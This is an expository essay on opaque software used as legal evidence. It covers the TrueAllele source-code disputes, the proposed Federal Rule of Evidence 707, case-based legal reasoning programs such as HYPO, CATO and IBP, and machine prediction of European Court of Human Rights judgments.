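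A likelihood ratio is also not the probability that the suspect is the source. Suppose the ratio is 1,000 and, before the test, 10,001 people are equally likely to have left the DNA. The odds on the suspect are then 1 to 10,000. Multiplying by the ratio gives 1,000 to 10,000, or a probability of about 9%. The New Jersey judges blurred this distinction by describing the ratio as a comparison between the probability that the defendant contributed and the probability that someone else did. A court can make that comparison only after adding the other evidence. A plain account of what the ratio means would have corrected the mistake, but access to the source code would not have.

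### The company's terms and the court's order

No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele, so the state requested a Frye hearing, in which a judge decides whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept a method. Mark Perlin, who created TrueAllele and co-founded Cybergenetics, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code (the program's instructions as programmers write them), test records, bug reports and change logs.

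Perlin replied that the code was a trade secret and that at least ten other groups had developed similar software. The code had about 170,000 lines, and he estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. Cybergenetics offered to let an expert look at the code on a stand-alone computer, at a place and time the company chose, under supervision and video recording. The expert could take only handwritten notes, had to surrender them afterwards, and would automatically owe $1,000,000 for a breach. Adams answered that he needed to compile and run the code, consult specialists in other fields and document what he found, and that no expert would accept that liability.

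The company and the prosecutors dropped some conditions, including the surrender of notes, but kept the handwriting rule and the automatic liability. They also wanted the defence to carry $3 million of insurance. The trial judge refused the defence request in June 2020, noting that the state was willing to let an expert view the code.

The appeal judges reversed that decision. They held that a defendant who shows a particular need may examine the code and development records of novel DNA software under a protective order, a court order that limits what recipients may do with the material. They relied heavily on a 2016 report in which the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology called for independent scientists to check whether such programs use valid methods and carry them out correctly. Nobody outside Cybergenetics had checked whether TrueAllele carried out its methods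 correctly.

Perlin's estimate that reading the code would take eight and a half years worked against him, because the judges took it as proof that inspecting the code and copying parts of it by hand would be useless. They also noted that companies in patent cases exchange source code under protective orders, and that a model order from a federal court in California contains no automatic financial penalty.

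Eighteen other courts had refused access to TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges called these rulings a "house of cards" because later courts had relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision, which had accepted Perlin's own assurance that validation studies were the best test. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and advised on the seventh.

The order gave Pickett access to the source code, which lets an expert check whether the program does what its maker described and rerun the calculation with changes. This differs from the explanations that Loomis lacked, because source code does not, as a feature attribution might, show why the program linked Pickett to the revolver.

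### Errors in rival programs

The judges' best example was FST, a program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered the release of its code, Adams and others found that it dropped some locations from the calculation without any notice to the user. This step was missing from the published descriptions and validation materials, and it may have been added after a validation study. The city stopped using FST.

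Their other example, STRmix, is weaker. The court says at the start of its ruling that analysts discovered errors in STRmix once its makers had to reveal the code, but concedes much later that testing had detected errors first. Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, computer scientists who advised the court, wrote that one fault affected sixty criminal cases and required new likelihood ratios in twenty-four. A newspaper report cited in a footnote described the old and new ratios as apparently the same. Thirteen days after the ruling, STRmix's developers (2021) published a list of statements about the program that they considered incorrect. The argument that only the code will reveal some errors therefore rests mostly on FST, which supports it fairly well.

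### Courts that did not ask for the code

On the day STRmix's developers replied, prosecutors asked the New Jersey judges to reconsider, arguing that the judges had relied on incorrect information (Cybergenetics, *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code*, 2021). Other courts mostly reached the opposite result. New York's highest court admitted TrueAllele results without disclosure of the code in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), although the New York Appellate Digest notes that it is still undecided whether a future defendant could get access under a protective order. In New Jersey, trial judge Lemieux (2025) refused to exclude STRmix results from the case against Paul Caneiro.

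A federal appeals court gave the fullest answer to *Pickett* in March 2026. Pennsylvania police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identity card. The state laboratory could not say whether his DNA was on the gun, but TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026) wrote for three judges that this evidence was "reliable enough" for a federal trial even without the source code. No jury heard the evidence, because Anderson had pleaded guilty while keeping his right to appeal on this point.

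Federal courts use the Daubert test, under which the judge considers whether a method can be tested, how often it errs, and whether it has been peer reviewed, is governed by standards and is generally accepted. Anderson's lawyers already had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and a computer running TrueAllele with about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it on. Bove thought they could have used these to show that the program fails, and called the request for more a "fishing expedition". He added that other rules, not Daubert, govern disclosure in criminal cases.

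The two courts were therefore answering somewhat different questions. The New Jersey judges asked what a defendant needs to challenge the program before a judge rules on it, whereas Bove asked whether the government had shown enough for a jury to hear the result. The courts also disagreed about whose acceptance counts. The New Jersey judges included computer scientists among the relevant experts, while Forensic's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, a column by Perlin, reports that the federal judges looked only to forensic geneticists.

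### What validation studies show about one result

In a validation study, researchers mix DNA from known people, run the program, and count how often it links someone who was not in the mixture or misses someone who was. Other studies use samples from real casework. A 2014 study by Perlin and Virginia's forensic laboratory found false links in 0.005% of comparisons, or one in 20,000. Perlin put the rate for human analysts at 2% to 6%. But for Anderson's result, he gave an error rate of about one in 146 trillion. That rate is too small to observe in an experiment. It is calculated from the program's model of how DNA varies, so its accuracy depends on the model's accuracy.

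The New Jersey judges argued that a laboratory can check a breathalyser against a blood test, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against, because it expresses uncertainty under a set of assumptions. They were right about a single ratio, but a large number of ratios can be tested together. If a program computes its ratios correctly, people who did not contribute to a sample should get a ratio of 1,000 or more at most once in 1,000 comparisons. This is because data that produce such a ratio are at least 1,000 times more probable if the person did contribute, and no probability can exceed 1. So 27,000 comparisons with non-contributors should produce no more than about 27 ratios that high. Many more would reveal a fault without anyone reading the code. However, this method cannot check ratios in the trillions, and it tests the program's results as a whole rather than Anderson's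 result.

Cybergenetics also ran the data from Anderson's gun through five other programs. Bove wrote that each gave a ratio similar to TrueAllele's. According to Perlin's column, the five ratios were 1,710, 2,300, 111 million, 2.56 trillion and 17.2 trillion. All five support Anderson as the source, but the highest is ten billion times the lowest. With 10,001 possible sources and no other evidence, the probability that he was the source would be about 15% using the lowest ratio and practically 100% using the highest. A low ratio is not necessarily an error, since a program that uses less of the information in a sample will find weaker evidence in it. But a judge who knows only that the programs agreed would be misled about how firm the 11.5 trillion figure is.

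Validation studies also protect a defendant only if they resemble his case. In *Pickett*, the technology group Upturn pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used on the revolver was newer than every validation study the state cited. Heimdahl and Matthews added that software can be right on every tested sample and wrong on the next, because its behaviour may change abruptly between inputs. A federal court acted on a similar concern in 2025. The judge excluded DNA evidence partly because six biological relatives had used the same comforter and the laboratory had gaps in its ability to handle such an unusually complex sample, according to a brief on the *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* page of NACDL, an association of defence lawyers.

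### Reliability in place of explanation

Some philosophers think a good track record can replace an explanation. Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has long worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, relying on trials instead. He would judge opaque diagnostic software by the same standard.

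Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma make the idea more exact in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a person is justified in believing an output if the process that produced it usually gives true results, even if no one can follow that process. Evidence of reliability comes from checking and testing the software, seeing whether its results hold up when conditions change, its history of success and failure, and expert knowledge. They don't think justified belief settles what to do. A doctor who is justified in believing an output must still deliberate about whether to act on it, and a judge is in much the same position.

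*Pickett* is closer to an application of computational reliabilism than to a defeat for it. The judges asked for a check that the software implements its method, which reliabilists already count as evidence. They did not ask for a program that a layperson could follow. FST had validation studies and years of use in court, but both were misleading because the program did not do what its descriptions said. A reliabilist can accept this and conclude that courts should be stricter about what counts as proof of reliability.

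*Accuracy is not all you need!* makes the opposing case, that people cannot spot a system's errors without explanations. A system can have excellent average accuracy and still give users no way to tell which outputs are wrong. Later symptoms may expose a wrong diagnosis in a hospital, but a wrongly convicted defendant may never get comparable evidence, so he has more need to catch the error at trial. The kind of explanation he needs depends on the error. An attribution showing which locations drove Pickett's ratio could have revealed that it depended mostly on one doubtful reading. It would probably not have revealed a step like FST's, in which the program discarded data before the calculation.

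Ljupcho Grozdanovski, a legal scholar, draws a related distinction in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* (2024), which examines disputes about harm caused by AI. One type of explanation lets courts and litigants see whether a system's makers complied with the applicable standards. Another shows how the system works and why it produced the harmful decision. He argues that a fair trial needs both, since litigants cannot argue effectively about a cause they do not understand. In Anderson's case, the validation studies and published standards gave the judges enough to admit the evidence. But Anderson wanted to know what might have gone wrong with one swab, and he had a working copy of the program without an explanation of its result.

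### When a high probability is not enough

Even if everyone agrees that a program is reliable, a high probability can seem a poor basis for a verdict. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a woman who breaks her legs when a weaving cab forces her to swerve at night. She cannot identify the cab, but Red Cab operated six of the ten cabs in town that night, so it is 60% likely that Red Cab is to blame. Civil courts normally require only more than 50%, yet most people feel that the company should not have to pay on this evidence. Thomson argues that the number of red cabs has no suitable causal link to the accident. If a witness had seen a red cab, the cab itself would have caused the testimony.

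David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, distinguish the two kinds of evidence by whether they would have been different if the facts had been different. If a green cab had caused the accident, the witness would probably have said so, but Red Cab would still have had six of the ten cabs. They call evidence like the witness's testimony sensitive, and argue that courts should care about sensitivity because of incentives. If a court will hold people liable on statistics that stay the same whatever they do, being careful no longer protects them.

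Some opaque outputs, unlike the cab statistics, are sensitive to the facts of the case. If Anderson's DNA had not been on the gun, the swab would have contained something else, and TrueAllele would very probably have returned a low ratio. The calculation uses population statistics, but it starts from a trace that somebody left. Loomis's risk score is much closer to the cab statistics, since his record would have produced the same rating whether or not he was going to reoffend. Publishing the COMPAS formula would make the score transparent but would not make it sensitive to whether he would reoffend.

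There is still a good argument for explanation, because whether an output is sensitive depends on what the program reacts to, which can't be seen in an opaque program. Suppose a neural network compares voices and is right in 99% of tests, but reacts partly to the sound of the telephone. Different speakers use different telephones in most tests, so the flaw hardly affects the results. In the case before the court, the suspect's brother may have made the call on the suspect's phone, and the network would then have reported a match whoever was speaking. The judge thinks the output is sensitive to who was speaking, as a witness's testimony would be, but for this defendant it is no more sensitive than a count of red cabs, and the 99% figure does not help her tell the difference.

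I would not go as far as saying that only an explanation can settle it.

The defence could record several people on that phone and run the recordings through the program. They would need a working copy of it, but not a readable account of the network. Perlin complains in his column that Anderson's lawyers had this kind of opportunity and tested nothing. Excluding insensitive evidence can also lead a court to make more mistakes, for example if it rejects a statistic that is right 95% of the time but trusts eyewitnesses who are right 80% of the time.

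### Proposed Rule 707

Pickett's and Anderson's lawyers could at least question Perlin. Sometimes nobody in court can answer questions about the software, for instance when a police officer runs a photograph through a facial recognition program and reports the match. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably, but it does not clearly cover output presented without an expert.

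In May 2025 the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 to publish a new Rule 707 for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. The draft would apply Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would govern the same conclusion from a human witness. It exempted the output of basic scientific instruments.

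Most commentators thought that "machine-generated" was too broad. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, the term covers a computer printout. The foundation also feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that parties can already offer AI evidence without an expert (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). Some critics saw no problem to solve yet. One witness had found no case in which a party offered conclusions from generative AI without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases.

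The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new text replaces "machine-generated evidence" with evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence" and requires reasonable notice to the other side (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The party offering the output must ordinarily provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

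An accompanying note covers systems whose results nobody can explain. It says judges should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by proving a low error rate, for example through validation studies. How readily judges accept such proof matters a great deal, because the note's description of an inexplicable system would fit most large neural networks. Under the note, judges should also ask whether the opponent and independent evaluators had access to the system, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. These questions are closer to what Pickett's lawyers wanted than the four requirements are.

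The committee did not send the revised draft out for comment. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, the committee wanted technical experts to examine the draft first and scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Rule 707 remains a draft in late 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

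## Programs that explain case outcomes with legal arguments

An expert on TrueAllele can explain how the program arrives at a likelihood ratio, but a judge still has to turn that explanation, which is about alleles and probabilities, into a legal reason. Since the 1980s, some researchers in AI and law have tried to avoid that step by writing programs that compare a new dispute with decided cases, as lawyers do, so that the program's reasoning is already a legal argument.

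Much of this work uses American trade secrets law, under which a company (the plaintiff) can sue someone for taking its confidential business information. The plaintiff must show that the information was valuable, that the plaintiff made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and that the defendant either got the information by improper means or used it in breach of confidence.

### HYPO and the three-step argument

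Edwina Rissland and her doctoral student Kevin Ashley presented the program HYPO in 1987. It contained 33 trade secrets cases, which Ashley described using thirteen "dimensions". Three are scales that run from favouring one side to favouring the other. One measures how much time and money the defendant saved, another counts the outsiders the plaintiff told, and the third ranks security measures in eight steps, from minimal precautions up to confidentiality agreements with employees. The other ten have only one or two values, such as whether the defendant paid an employee of the plaintiff to switch jobs. According to Bench-Capon, in *HYPO'S Legacy*, a statistical model would have been unsuitable because it needs hundreds or thousands of cases, and because lawyers don't reason that way.

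HYPO's arguments have three steps. One side cites a precedent, an earlier decision that supports its position. The other side distinguishes the precedent by pointing to a difference that makes it a poor guide to the new dispute, and cites counterexamples, which are precedents at least as similar to the dispute but with the opposite result. The first side then answers these points.

Ashley's book uses *USM v. Marson*, a 1979 Massachusetts case about the manufacture of rivets, to show how HYPO sets out each side's arguments without picking a winner. The best precedent for USM, the plaintiff, is *Space Aero v. Darling*. The defence can reply that USM, unlike the plaintiff in *Space Aero*, had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, and can cite two cases that defendants won.

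### CATO and its factors

Ashley later built CATO with Vincent Aleven to teach law students how to distinguish cases. It replaces dimensions with factors. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side, and it is either present in a case or absent. As *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) sets out, CATO has thirteen factors for each side. These are six from each list:

| Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
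|---|---|
| The defendant deceived the plaintiff | The information was available from public sources |
| The defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee | Others could reverse-engineer the product (work out the secret by examining it) |
| The plaintiff took security measures | The plaintiff told outsiders |
| The defendant signed a confidentiality agreement | The plaintiff took no security measures |
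| Only the plaintiff made such a product | The defendant developed its product independently |
| The two products are identical | The plaintiff revealed the information in negotiations with the defendant |

Suppose a glue maker sues a rival that bribed one of the glue maker's chemists to hand over a formula. The glue maker had kept the formula in a safe but had also shown it to some suppliers, and a competent laboratory could work it out from the glue. This invented dispute, adapted from Prakken and Ratsma's *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, has two precedents.

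| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception precedent | Deception, security measures | Publicly available, told outsiders | Plaintiff |
| Bribery precedent | Bribery | Publicly available, told outsiders | Defendant |
| Glue dispute | Bribery, security measures | Reverse-engineering possible, told outsiders | Undecided |

The glue maker cites the deception precedent, where the winning plaintiff had also protected its secret and also disclosed it to outsiders. The rival replies that nobody deceived the glue maker, and that nobody in the earlier case had shown that reverse-engineering was possible. The rival then cites the bribery precedent as a counterexample, because the defendant in that case won despite having bribed an employee. The glue maker answers that the plaintiff in the bribery case had no security measures and that its information was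 publicly available.

A difference helps the rival only if it makes the glue maker's case weaker than the precedent. If the rival had signed a confidentiality agreement, for example, the case would also differ from the deception precedent, but that difference would help the glue maker.

CATO also groups its factors under more general headings, which show students how much a distinction matters. Deception and bribery are both questionable means of getting information, so the glue maker can play down the missing deception by pointing to the bribe. The glue maker can also argue that reverse-engineering and public sources are just two ways the information was available anyway. If the new case has no related factor to use as a substitute, the distinction is serious.

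### When a precedent binds

These arguments don't tell a judge whether she is free to decide either way. The philosopher John Horty has given a precise rule for this, which Prakken and Ratsma adopt. A precedent binds when the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. Let W be the winner's factors in the precedent and L the loser's. In the new case, let P be the factors for the side that won the precedent and O the factors against it. The precedent binds if

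W ⊆ P and O ⊆ L

The new case must have every factor that helped the winner of the earlier case, and any factor against that side must also have been present in the earlier case.

The deception precedent fails both conditions in the glue dispute:

W = {deception, security measures}, but P = {bribery, security measures}

O = {reverse-engineering, told outsiders}, but L = {publicly available, told outsiders}

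The bribery precedent doesn't bind in the rival's favour either, because the glue maker took security measures and its information was not publicly available. The judge can therefore decide for either side without contradicting a precedent. If the rival had also tricked the glue maker, and no laboratory could work out the formula, then P would be {deception, bribery, security measures} and O would be {told outsiders}. Both conditions would hold, and the glue maker would have to win.

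Another version of Horty's rule uses the reason that decided the precedent, which may include only some of the winner's factors. If the court had written that the security measures alone justified its decision, W would contain only {security measures}. The precedent would then bind even in disputes without deception, as long as the defendant had no new factor. The glue dispute would still be open because of the reverse-engineering. On this version, the reasons a judge states affect later litigants as well as the parties before her.

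Precedents will leave most disputes open because there are far more ways to pair the two sides' factors than any court will ever rank. With thirteen possible factors for each side, each party has 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sets of factors, which can be paired in about 67 million ways.

### IBP and the use of issues

A program can get more out of a few precedents by dividing a case into legal issues. Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley's program IBP (Issue-Based Prediction) assigns the factors to five issues. It then combines the issues according to the legal test, which requires that the information was valuable, that the plaintiff kept it secret, and that the defendant either used improper means or used the information in breach of confidence. When the factors on an issue conflict, IBP looks for precedents that resolve the conflict. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) notes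 that the rule about binding precedents can also work one issue at a time.

This helps the glue maker. On secrecy, its security measures count in its favour and its talk with suppliers counts against it. The plaintiff in the deception precedent had the same combination and won, so the court must have found its efforts to keep the secret sufficient. On improper means, the bribe supports the glue maker and no factor supports the other side. The parties can therefore spend their time on the question of value, in particular whether a formula deserves protection if a laboratory could have worked it out.

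IBP predicted 170 of 186 outcomes correctly (91%), compared with 88% for the best general machine-learning program in the comparison. A version of HYPO adapted for prediction abstained in 50 cases but was right in 127 of the other 136. Bench-Capon says the comparison is a little unfair to HYPO because its designers did not intend it to make predictions. Still, a court might prefer a program that gives no answer when the precedents conflict.

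IBP's reasons are partly statistical, however. It ignores an issue if every factor bearing on it is weak, and it counts a factor as weak if the side it favours wins only slightly more often than usual when the factor is present. If reverse-engineering were weak, IBP would drop the question of value and predict a win for the glue maker. A judge could hardly justify ignoring the rival's main argument on the ground that defendants who make it win only slightly more often than usual.

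### Defending another program's output

HYPO, CATO and IBP produce arguments through their own reasoning. Prakken and Ratsma use the same kind of argument to explain the output of a different program, which may be opaque. Their method needs only that program's training cases, which it treats as precedents, and the output, which it treats as a verdict that one side must defend.

Suppose a neural network predicts that the glue maker will win. The method cites the most similar training case with the same outcome, here the deception precedent, then lists and answers every objection an opponent could make to it. The bribe replaces the missing deception, and the possibility of reverse-engineering replaces public availability. With these replacements, the precedent has exactly the same factors as the glue dispute and would be binding, so the counterexample no longer counts against it.

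The prediction is justified only if bribery is as bad as deception and a secret that a laboratory could work out deserves as much protection as one already available from public sources. The rival's lawyer can dispute either assumption without knowing anything about neural networks.

But these may have nothing to do with how the network reached its prediction. Suppose most plaintiffs in the training data whose products others could reverse-engineer happened to have won, so the network counts reverse-engineering in the plaintiff's favour. The explanation would be the same, and would still list reverse-engineering as a point against the glue maker. Prakken and Ratsma write that the explanation can "fully deviate" from the way the prediction model works, because it shows how a different model could justify the result. In the terms used for judges, it gives a justifying reason, which need not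 be the motivating one.

The method can also defend the opposite result. If the network had predicted a win for the rival, the argument would start from the bribery precedent and rest on the assumption that the glue maker's safe made no difference. Prakken and Ratsma prove that a defence exists whenever the data contain a case with the outcome being defended and at least one shared factor in its favour, because the method allows the reply that a difference does not matter. A judge would therefore learn more from seeing the defences of both outcomes and comparing the assumptions each one needs.

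Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on data about mushrooms, departing customers and university admissions, so the results are only weak evidence of how it would perform on court cases. For more than 90% of the entries in each full data set, the method found a precedent with no relevant difference. In the customer data, it found one for 96.9% of the tested program's correct predictions and 93.5% of its wrong ones, so finding one was almost no evidence that a prediction was right. It was better evidence in the admissions data, where the figures were 95% and 69%. On average, there were also dozens of equally good precedents, so the choice among them is rather arbitrary. Nobody tested whether people understood the explanations.

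### A model of the right to a fair hearing

Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, returned to the older approach, in which the program reaches an outcome by working through the legal argument. They modelled Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing. They used guides to the case law to build a tree with the verdict at the top, issues below it, factors below those, and questions for a lawyer to answer at the bottom, such as whether the authorities kept the defendant from seeing a lawyer. Each point in the tree has its own condition. For instance, a hearing counts as fair and public only if the court was impartial, the case took a reasonable time, the two sides had equal opportunities, and several other requirements were met. The program prints a sentence as it settles each point, and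 these sentences make up the explanation.

In the main test, the researchers used 30 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, half of which had found a violation of Article 6. They read each judgment, answered the program's questions, and compared the program's verdict with the Court's. The program matched the Court in 14 of the 15 violation cases and in all 15 others. The researchers report an accuracy of 97% when they include ten cases from an earlier test. A program trained on the text of the Court's judgments had reached 84% on 80 Article 6 cases.

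That comparison favours the hand-built model. With only 30 cases, its real accuracy could be as low as about 83%. The program also assumes there was no violation unless a factor indicates one, and none of the 15 cases without a violation contained such a factor, so they were easy. Most importantly, people supplied the answers after reading judgments that the Court had written to justify its decisions. Once someone has established that the authorities denied a defendant a lawyer, most of the legal work is done. Collenette and colleagues make a similar criticism of the learning programs, which also take their facts from finished judgments. The test shows that the tree combines the Court's findings correctly, which is useful, but not that the program could predict the outcome of a pending case.

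This design let the researchers trace the program's only mistake, in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, to one factor that they had wrongly marked as present. Correcting that factor would have corrected the verdict. The defence in *Loomis* could not trace errors in COMPAS this way, because it had the questionnaire answers but not the calculation that turned them into risk scores.

The researchers also asked lawyers about a related tool, which advises whether the Court would agree to consider an application at all. Three lawyers tried an early version and fourteen a later one. Most found the tool useful and thought its explanations justified its advice. The tool shows only the part of the reasoning that led to a refusal, because the full printout of the Article 6 program would overwhelm a layperson. One lawyer asked for references to the leading cases, which a judge or an opponent would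 also need. The survey did not test whether anyone could use the explanations to find a mistake or overturn a result.

### Are arguments easier to contest?

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* makes the broadest claim for this approach. In it, Prajescu and Confalonieri argue that European law requires explanations that people can understand and contest. They consider argumentation the best method for providing these because a party can add a new argument and see whether the result changes. They say that explanations by example or by rule "cannot be challenged".

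This last point is not true in general. The short rule Rudin and colleagues derived for predicting arrests is easy to challenge because anyone can read it. HYPO, which Prajescu and Confalonieri describe with approval, argues from examples. Their comparison also leaves out feature attribution, the method people most often propose for opaque programs, and they report no experiment.

An example from Prajescu and Confalonieri tests the claim well. A driver hits a pedestrian who crossed on a red light. The pedestrian's side argues that the driver is at fault and supports this with four more arguments: she is a child who does not understand traffic rules, the driver was speeding, he was distracted, and he had enough time to stop. The driver argues that the pedestrian is at fault because she crossed on red and ran out unpredictably, and adds that he reacted as well as he could. Prajescu and Confalonieri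 use a standard method in which an argument stands if the arguments on its side defeat every attack on it. They conclude that the pedestrian wins because her set of five arguments is larger than the driver's set of four.

The method judges a set of arguments by whether it answers the objections to it, not by how many arguments it contains. The driver's set fails because it doesn't answer the objections about his speeding or the pedestrian's age. The pedestrian's set stands only if the driver was distracted. If he reacted as well as he could, her claim fails because she ran out unpredictably, and his claim still fails because he was speeding. The method therefore leaves the case undecided until the court finds out whether he was distracted.

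The mistake counts against their position because it shows that a formal argument can look authoritative and still give the wrong answer, even when experts write it. But it also supports their position, because anyone with the list of attacks can find the error by hand and see which fact the case depends on, which would be much harder with a table of percentages.

Feature attribution is better for challenging the prediction itself. In the glue dispute, a faithful attribution would show that the network counted reverse-engineering in the plaintiff's favour, which the argument from precedent would hide. The rival needs that information to show that the prediction is worthless, as well as the argument to show that the law is on his side.

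*Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques for explaining ECtHR case outcome* (2026) reports that lawyers disagreed with the passages that attribution tools picked out. This is some evidence that they are dissatisfied with attribution explanations, but not that they would prefer arguments. Prakken and Ratsma mention an experiment in which people considered decisions less just when the explanation relied on similar cases than when it took another form. They suggest that people may have understood the case-based explanations better, which would count in the method's favour, but the experiment did not measure understanding. The claim that argumentation is better is plausible but will remain unproven until someone gives litigants both kinds of explanation and counts the errors they find.

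### Who decides that a factor is present?

The usual objection to these programs is that they require too much work. Experts had to read and describe all 148 of CATO's cases. Collenette and colleagues say they avoided much of this work by using published guides to the law instead of analysing past cases one by one. They also point out that someone has to write a description of the facts for programs that learn from text, too. The law firm Weightmans has used the same method for claims about hearing loss caused by noise at work, so the amount of work is not always prohibitive. But each new area of law needs a new model, and someone has to answer the questions for each new case.

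More fundamentally, the parties may disagree about whether a factor is present at all. Collenette and colleagues quote two trade secrets rulings that show how this differs from a disagreement about how to weigh factors. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), an Alabama court noted that courts had protected secrets even though others in the field could easily duplicate them. That ruling concerns weight, and the glue maker could cite it on the question that IBP left open. In *Technicon v. Curtis 1000* (1984), the parties disputed whether the information was easy to duplicate. The Delaware court held that it was not, because more than two thousand hours of work had not produced a fully functional product.

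CATO can represent the argument in *Mason*, but in a case like *Technicon* an expert has to settle the main dispute before the program starts. HYPO's graded dimensions work better here because lawyers can argue about where a case lies on a scale. Designers can also replace a broad question with narrower ones, such as how many hours the work took. The judge must still decide which witness to believe about the hours. Disputed evidence may be the only issue in a litigant's case, as it was for Aydın, who disagreed with the Turkish authorities about what two telephone calls meant.

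CATO also assumes that each factor always favours the same side. Prakken and Ratsma accept that this assumption may not always hold, and that their method may work less well for programs that combine their inputs in complicated ways. A judge can say that a fact helps the plaintiff in one setting and harms the plaintiff in another, but a program like CATO needs a separate factor for each setting.

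The law also changes. A model built from old precedents will give outdated answers, and a landmark ruling may introduce a consideration that the model does not include. A hand-built model is easy to repair if everyone agrees what the new ruling means. In the Article 6 tree, each conclusion depends only on the points directly below it, so an expert can change one condition without disturbing the rest. A learning program needs new training, and at first it has very few new cases to learn from. If people disagree about what the ruling means, the expert who edits the tree is taking a side in a legal argument, and the program's users ought to know that.

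### Language models as factor finders

Researchers have long tried to automate the search for factors. Brüninghaus and Ashley built a program called SMILE to find CATO's factors in case summaries and pass them to IBP. Together, the two programs predicted the outcome correctly in roughly 70% of cases, compared with 91% when people supplied the factors. Language models can read an ordinary description of a dispute, so they are an obvious replacement for SMILE.

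Collenette and colleagues hope to use machine learning to find the factors in a case and a hand-built model to reason with them. People could check the hand-built model once but would have to check the factors in every case, which is easier if they know why each factor counts. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) evaluates how language models reason with CATO's factors and gives a reason for each one. For example, revealing information in negotiations counts against the plaintiff because the plaintiff gave its property away. A lawyer who knows that reason can object if a language model reports the factor in a case where the plaintiff revealed only a product's price.

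Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, trained a simple classifier to detect whether a passage contained a given factor. The classifier used a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the passage. The study covered three small open models and about 7,900 short passages, nearly all written by another language model. For all 26 factors, the classifier almost perfectly separated passages that contained the factor from those that did not.

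It is too early to rely on this in court. A classifier that used only words and pairs of words did nearly as well, so the passages may have been too easy. Each passage had only two to four sentences, and Zhang and Ashley did not test long judgments or disputed facts. In the smallest model, the same signal was the strongest for both "others could reverse-engineer the product" and "the defendant did reverse-engineer it". These are different factors in CATO, and the difference would matter to the glue maker's rival, who could have reverse-engineered the glue but bribed a chemist instead.

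If the method works on real cases, it could bring legal arguments closer to faithful explanations. If a model summarises the glue dispute and leaves out the safe, its activations might show whether it failed to detect the security measures or detected them and then omitted them. But a factor that is readable from the activations may not have affected the output. Zhang and Ashley suggest testing this by suppressing or strengthening the factor's signal and checking whether the model's answer changes.

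## Predicting European Court of Human Rights judgments for the right reasons

Most researchers who apply machine learning to court cases don't use factors. They give a program the text and results of thousands of past cases, and it learns which patterns of words go with which result. No lawyer has to describe the cases first. But the program may predict a result correctly from something that has no legal bearing on it.

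Researchers often test prediction methods on the European Court of Human Rights because it publishes its judgments online and writes them all in the same order, from the procedure and the facts to the law and the outcome. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions. At least 27 of them concerned this court, and one of those reported 98% accuracy. A newer benchmark, *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), covers the compensation the Court awards for non-financial harm.

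### The first experiments

In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues used 584 cases about inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. The Court had found a violation in exactly half of them, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their program counted common words and phrases, grouped related phrases into topics, and gave each one a weight for or against a violation. On cases not used in training, the best version was right 79% of the time.

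The Court's account of the events predicted the outcome better than its legal section did (76% against 62%). Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and much less to legal rules. This support is weak, as they partly concede, because 360 of the 584 cases had no separate legal section.

Other results suggest that the program's predictions were sometimes correct for reasons no lawyer would give. It did better than chance even when given only the procedural section, which contains details such as the applicant's name and country and the case's history in the national courts. It also correctly predicted "no violation" in some cases where someone had died and the relatives complained of inhuman treatment as a secondary point. In such cases the Court concentrates on the right to life and rarely considers the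 treatment separately, so a lawyer would have been wrong to read the prediction as a view about the treatment.

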